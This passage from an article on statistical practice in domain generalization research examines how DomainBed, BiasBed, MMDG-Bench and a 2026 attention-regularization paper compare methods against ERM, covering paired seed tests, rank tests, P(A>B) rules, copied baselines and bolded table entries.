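| Group DRO | −1.4 | 0.18 | −1.8 to −1.0 |

Every interval ends below a one-point lead, even after correcting for division by n. The 2020 results therefore support the conclusion that none of the eight methods was a point better than ERM, on average over these seven datasets and with these implementations. CORAL also passes the equivalence test, with a 90% interval of −0.2 to 0.5. Its lead is about the largest we would expect by chance among eight methods identical to ERM.

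The 2021 results are less conclusive. CORAL's average lead was 0.9 points, with an SE of 0.32 by the same calculation, giving a 95% interval from about zero to 1.8. Correcting for division by n widens the interval to −0.2 to 2.0, so CORAL could be more than a point better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

The statement about the t-test makes sense only for averages. On single datasets, some of the 2021 improvements are far too large to be chance. ARM, a method that adapts to a batch of test examples, scored 56.2 ± 0.2 on Colored MNIST against 51.5 ± 0.1 for ERM, a lead of 21 SEs. An average can also hide differences between datasets. Mixup's gain on Office-Home and its loss on DomainNet almost cancel, and DomainNet alone accounts for three quarters of Group DRO's average deficit.

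A method can also easily tie with ERM in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty near zero. A search that finds such settings will produce ERM's accuracy even if the idea behind the method is useless. They add that a broad negative claim, such as that a method doesn't outperform ERM, can't be proved without specifying the experimental setting.

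### Pairing runs that share a seed

Researchers who run their own experiments can pair runs by seed and data split, just as readers can pair results by style or fold. The SE is then the SD of the differences divided by √n, and that SD follows from

SD_diff² = SD_A² + SD_B² − 2r × SD_A × SD_B,

where r is the correlation between the paired results.

Pairing increases the confidence interval's multiplier because n pairs give only n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three pairs, the 95% multiplier is 4.30, compared with 2.78 for two separate groups of three. If the methods have equal SDs, pairing three runs typically narrows the interval only when the correlation r is above about 0.6. With ten pairs, a correlation of 0.14 is enough.

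*Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (Rai and Kurmi, 2026) gives enough detail to show the effect. The paper proposes CAFC, a penalty that can be added to existing training methods. Attention weights determine how much each part of an image contributes to a network's features, and CAFC penalises the network if those features change when uninformative weights replace the learned ones.

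On PACS, ERM scored 78.5, 78.1 and 80.8 with three seeds, and ERM with CAFC scored 80.7, 81.0 and 82.7. The mean gain is 2.35 points, and the gains for the individual seeds are 2.2, 3.0 and 1.9. An unpaired test gives p = 0.09. A paired test gives p = 0.02, because the two methods' scores rise and fall together across seeds.

Rai and Kurmi pooled four training methods (ERM, CORAL, Group DRO and Mixup), with three seeds each, to get 12 pairs per dataset. CAFC improved 10 of the 12 pairs on PACS and all 12 on VLCS. The mean gain was 1.38 points on PACS (p = 0.0009) and 1.66 points on VLCS (p = 0.0002).

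These p-values assume that the 12 gains are independent, but each seed occurs four times and each training method three times. If a seed fixes a data split that suits CAFC, all four gains with that seed will be too high. If CAFC suits ERM, all three of ERM's gains will be high. A cautious reader can average the gains within each seed, or within each training method, and test the averages.

| Unit of analysis | Units | p-value on PACS | p-value on VLCS |
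|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair | 12 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| Seed | 3 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Training method | 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The seed averages vary no more than they would if all 12 gains were independent, so we see no sign that shared seeds caused a problem, though three seeds are too few for a strong check. The gains vary more between training methods. On VLCS, ERM gained 3.1 points and Mixup 0.9. There is good evidence that CAFC helps these four methods, but weaker evidence that it would help a fifth, because the evidence comes from only four methods and the 95% interval for the mean gain on VLCS runs from about 0.1 to 3.3 points.

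CAFC's gain on PACS could shrink or vanish with a stronger baseline. Rai and Kurmi's ERM averages 79.1% there, 6.6 points below DomainBed's, mostly because it scores 62.1% on sketches. Adding CAFC raises the average to 81.5%, which is still 4.2 points below DomainBed's plain ERM. The baseline is not a concern on VLCS, where their ERM scores 77.3% and DomainBed's scores 77.4%.

### Ranking methods across datasets

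Averages over datasets treat a point on Colored MNIST as equal to a point on DomainNet. The Friedman test avoids this by ranking the methods within each dataset. With k methods, N datasets and an average rank of Rⱼ for method j, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4 ].

It is large when some methods rank consistently higher than others. If it is significant, the Nemenyi test compares each pair of methods. Two methods differ at the 5% level if their average ranks are further apart than

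q × √( k(k + 1) / (6N) ),

where q allows for the number of pairs and equals 3.03 for eight methods.

In *BiasBed* (2023), Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues applied both tests to methods that try to make image models rely on shape instead of texture. They trained eight methods, including ERM, ten times each and tested them on ten datasets of photographs, silhouettes, drawings and altered images. The Friedman test rejected the hypothesis that all eight performed equally well (p = 0.000002), but the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between ERM and any other method. The comparison closest to significance was with ERM trained on images that another network had distorted (p = 0.053). When they left out three datasets that resembled some method's training images, that p-value rose to 0.24.

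Kalischek and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the methods equal, and their own table contains strong evidence of differences. Debiased, which trains on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, has a higher mean than ERM on all ten datasets. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, the chance of either one winning all ten would be only 0.2%, or 1.4% after a Bonferroni correction for the seven methods compared with ERM. The Nemenyi test, however, gives p = 0.21 for the same pair.

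The tests disagree because the Nemenyi test corrects for all 28 pairs of methods and uses ranks among all eight, so Debiased's rank advantage over ERM depends partly on how many other methods fall between them. A researcher who wants to know only whether new methods beat the baseline loses power by testing every pair. The simpler test still isn't conclusive, because three of the ten datasets are variants of ImageNet and the wins therefore aren't independent. With those three removed, the corrected p-value is 0.11.

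A rank test's sample size is the number of datasets. Kalischek and colleagues trained each method ten times, which makes the means more precise, but even a hundred runs would give only ten sets of ranks, one per dataset. A rank test can also miss large effects that reverse between datasets. ERM trained on images with randomised textures scored 53.7% on a dataset with conflicting shape and texture, against 22.2% for ordinary ERM, but 55.9% against 73.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The Nemenyi p-value for this pair is still 0.9.

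Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers typically use only three to five datasets, which gives tests across datasets very little power. With five datasets, even a method that wins on all of them has a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06, in a sign test. They mention an alternative from Dror and colleagues (2017), which accepts a method only if it improves on every dataset, with a correction for the number of datasets. This works well with a few datasets but becomes very strict with many.

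### The probability that one method outperforms another

With enough runs, even a very small difference becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend estimating P(A > B), the probability that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B. The researcher pairs the runs, ideally on the same data splits, and calculates the share of pairs in which A scores higher. A bootstrap over the pairs gives a confidence interval.

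"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" uses a confidence interval for the probability that method A outperforms method B. It accepts A as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, so that noise is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, so that the advantage could be large enough to matter. The paper uses 0.75 because that value separated noise from typical published improvements in its five tasks, but it says that the research community should set the standard.

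If two methods have normally distributed scores with the same SD, P(A > B) is 0.75 when their means are 0.95 SDs apart. The improvement needed to reach 0.75 therefore depends on the dataset. With ERM's SDs in WILDS, it is about 6 points on Camelyon17 and 0.4 points on RxRx1. This threshold suits a user who will train one network and wants to know which method is more likely to do better. It is less suitable for a researcher who wants to know whether an idea works, since a real gain of four points on Camelyon17 would count as too small.

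Bouthillier and colleagues simulated 50 runs of each method to compare this rule with common practice.

| Rule | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Require the means to differ by about two SDs | under 5% | about 90% |
| P(A > B), with both conditions | about 5% | about 30% |

The rule based on means does badly because its threshold is fixed at the average published improvement and doesn't shrink as more runs make the means more precise. A t-test would adjust for that precision, so the simulation is evidence against fixed thresholds, not against comparing means.

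The bootstrap is also unreliable with very few runs. If there are three pairs and A wins them all, every resample consists of wins, and the interval contains only the value 1. A then meets both conditions, although it would win all three pairs 12.5% of the time if the methods were identical. With five pairs, the chance of A winning them all falls to about 3%.

### Three seeds in MMDG-Bench

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* presents a benchmark called MMDG-Bench and finds, much like DomainBed, that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM.

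The paper reports SDs over three seeds for HAC, a dataset of actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. With video and sound, MOOSA averaged 70.95 (SD 1.26), SimMMDG 70.81 (1.13), MBCD 70.17 (0.95) and ERM 68.93 (1.59). The paper rightly calls the ranking of the top three unreliable. It also describes MOOSA's 2.0-point lead over ERM as comparable to the SDs, but the lead should be compared with the SE of the difference, which is 1.2 points when calculated from the printed SDs. This gives a 95% interval of −1.2 to 5.3 points and p = 0.16.

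Those SDs may be too large. For five of the nine methods, including ERM and MOOSA, the SD reported for the average accuracy matches the mean of the SDs for the three held-out domains. That mean equals the SD of the average only if the three domains' results are perfectly positively correlated across seeds, and otherwise it is too high. If the three domains varied independently, the SE of MOOSA's lead would be 0.7, the interval 0.1 to 3.9 and the p-value 0.04. Publishing each seed's average accuracy would let readers calculate the correct SDs.

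The paper reports each seed's ranking of the methods. A Friedman test on these ranks, with seeds in place of datasets, does not need the standard deviations.

| Method | Ranks with seeds 1, 2 and 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| SimMMDG | 1, 1, 2 | 1.3 |
| MOOSA | 2, 2, 1 | 1.7 |
| MBCD | 3, 4, 3 | 3.3 |
| CMRF | 5, 3, 6 | 4.7 |
| JAT | 4, 6, 4 | 4.7 |
| ERM | 6, 5, 7 | 6.0 |
| GMP | 8, 7, 5 | 6.7 |
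| RNA-Net | 7, 8, 8 | 7.7 |
| NEL | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 |

The Friedman statistic is 21.8, with p = 0.005, so the nine methods as tuned are not all equal. With nine methods and three seeds, two methods differ significantly under the Nemenyi test if their average ranks are at least 6.9 apart. Only SimMMDG and MOOSA differ from NEL by that much. Neither differs significantly from ERM, although both ranked above it with every seed.

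This ranking describes the methods as tuned. All three seeds reused the settings from one search, so if NEL's search found poor settings, NEL would rank last on every seed through bad luck. Repeating the search for even a few methods would show how much the ranking changes.

The claim of marginal gains is also hard to reconcile with MOOSA's 8.3-point lead over ERM on motor faults. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos, SimMMDG leads by 5.1 points when the models use video, sound and motion. Both leads are more than marginal, though they may be partly due to chance, since the averages have no SDs. The results better support the paper's other conclusion, that no method is best in every setting. MBCD is best on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound but last on motor faults. MOOSA beats ERM on HAC with the main networks but trails it by 0.9 points when transformers replace them.

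### Copied baselines and unequal tuning

When two methods' results come from different papers, as they usually did before DomainBed, a statistical test on the published figures doesn't account for differences in network, tuning and software.

A published gain can disappear when both methods are run under the same conditions. The best published PACS result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list in 2021 is the 87.8% reported in the 2020 paper that introduced RSC, which is 2.3 points above their ERM. When they ran RSC under the same conditions as ERM, it scored 85.2 ± 0.9, slightly below ERM's 85.5 ± 0.2. Network size alone can produce larger differences. ERM on PACS scored 79.1 ± 0.8 with ResNet-18 and 85.5 ± 0.2 with ResNet-50, so a new method that only matched ERM would appear to gain 6.4 points if it used ResNet-50 and was compared with a published ResNet-18 baseline.

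Papers from 2026 such as *Share First, Route What Remains* and *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* still copy baseline results instead of rerunning the baselines. Rerunning them can reverse the order of two methods, as happened with CORAL and ERM on PACS.

Rerunning the baselines doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In their experiments on unsupervised domain adaptation, Rai and Kurmi reran three earlier methods on their own network to check that their gains did not come from a stronger network. They used the hyperparameters published for the original network, and one method, NRC, fell from 89.4% to 82.3% on the Office31 dataset. They conclude that adding attention without regularising it can do harm, but the drop could instead come from hyperparameters that don't suit the new network. A new hyperparameter search for NRC would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

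MMDG-Bench gives every method a search of the same size, but this can favour ERM, which has few settings to tune. A method with more hyperparameters has more combinations to explore, and ten random draws cover them less well. The limited search could therefore help explain why other methods gain so little over ERM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* acknowledges that the search may not find each method's best settings, but argues that this can't explain the small gains because the handicap is the same for all methods.

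Both methods also have to use the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. In the experiments by Kalischek and colleagues, ERM scored 22.6% on line drawings at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and 32.6% at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the test images. A paper that used the test images to choose checkpoints for its own method but not for the baseline could report a ten-point gain even if the two methods were identical.

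### Bold type

Tables usually print the highest mean in bold, whatever its error. MMDG-Bench's main tables do this and underline the runner-up, and on HAC the bold method leads by 0.14 points. Rai and Kurmi print their 79.66% on Office-Home adaptation in bold, against a rival's 79.30%, in a table without standard deviations. Some of their supporting evidence has no error estimate either. They measured the effect of CAFC on attention with a single seed, and infer that their two techniques reinforce each other from an extra gain of 0.17 points.

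Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting every method within the significance bounds of the best one. For PACS in the 2020 DomainBed table, a Welch test of each method against the best, CORAL, would put seven of the nine in bold. These would include C-DANN, which has the lowest mean (82.8 ± 1.5), but not MMD (85.0 ± 0.2). C-DANN's results vary so much that, with three repetitions, the test can't rule out that it matches CORAL, while MMD's standard error is small enough for the test to separate it from CORAL. Because a method can be bolded on account of noisy results, the table should keep the standard errors next to the means.
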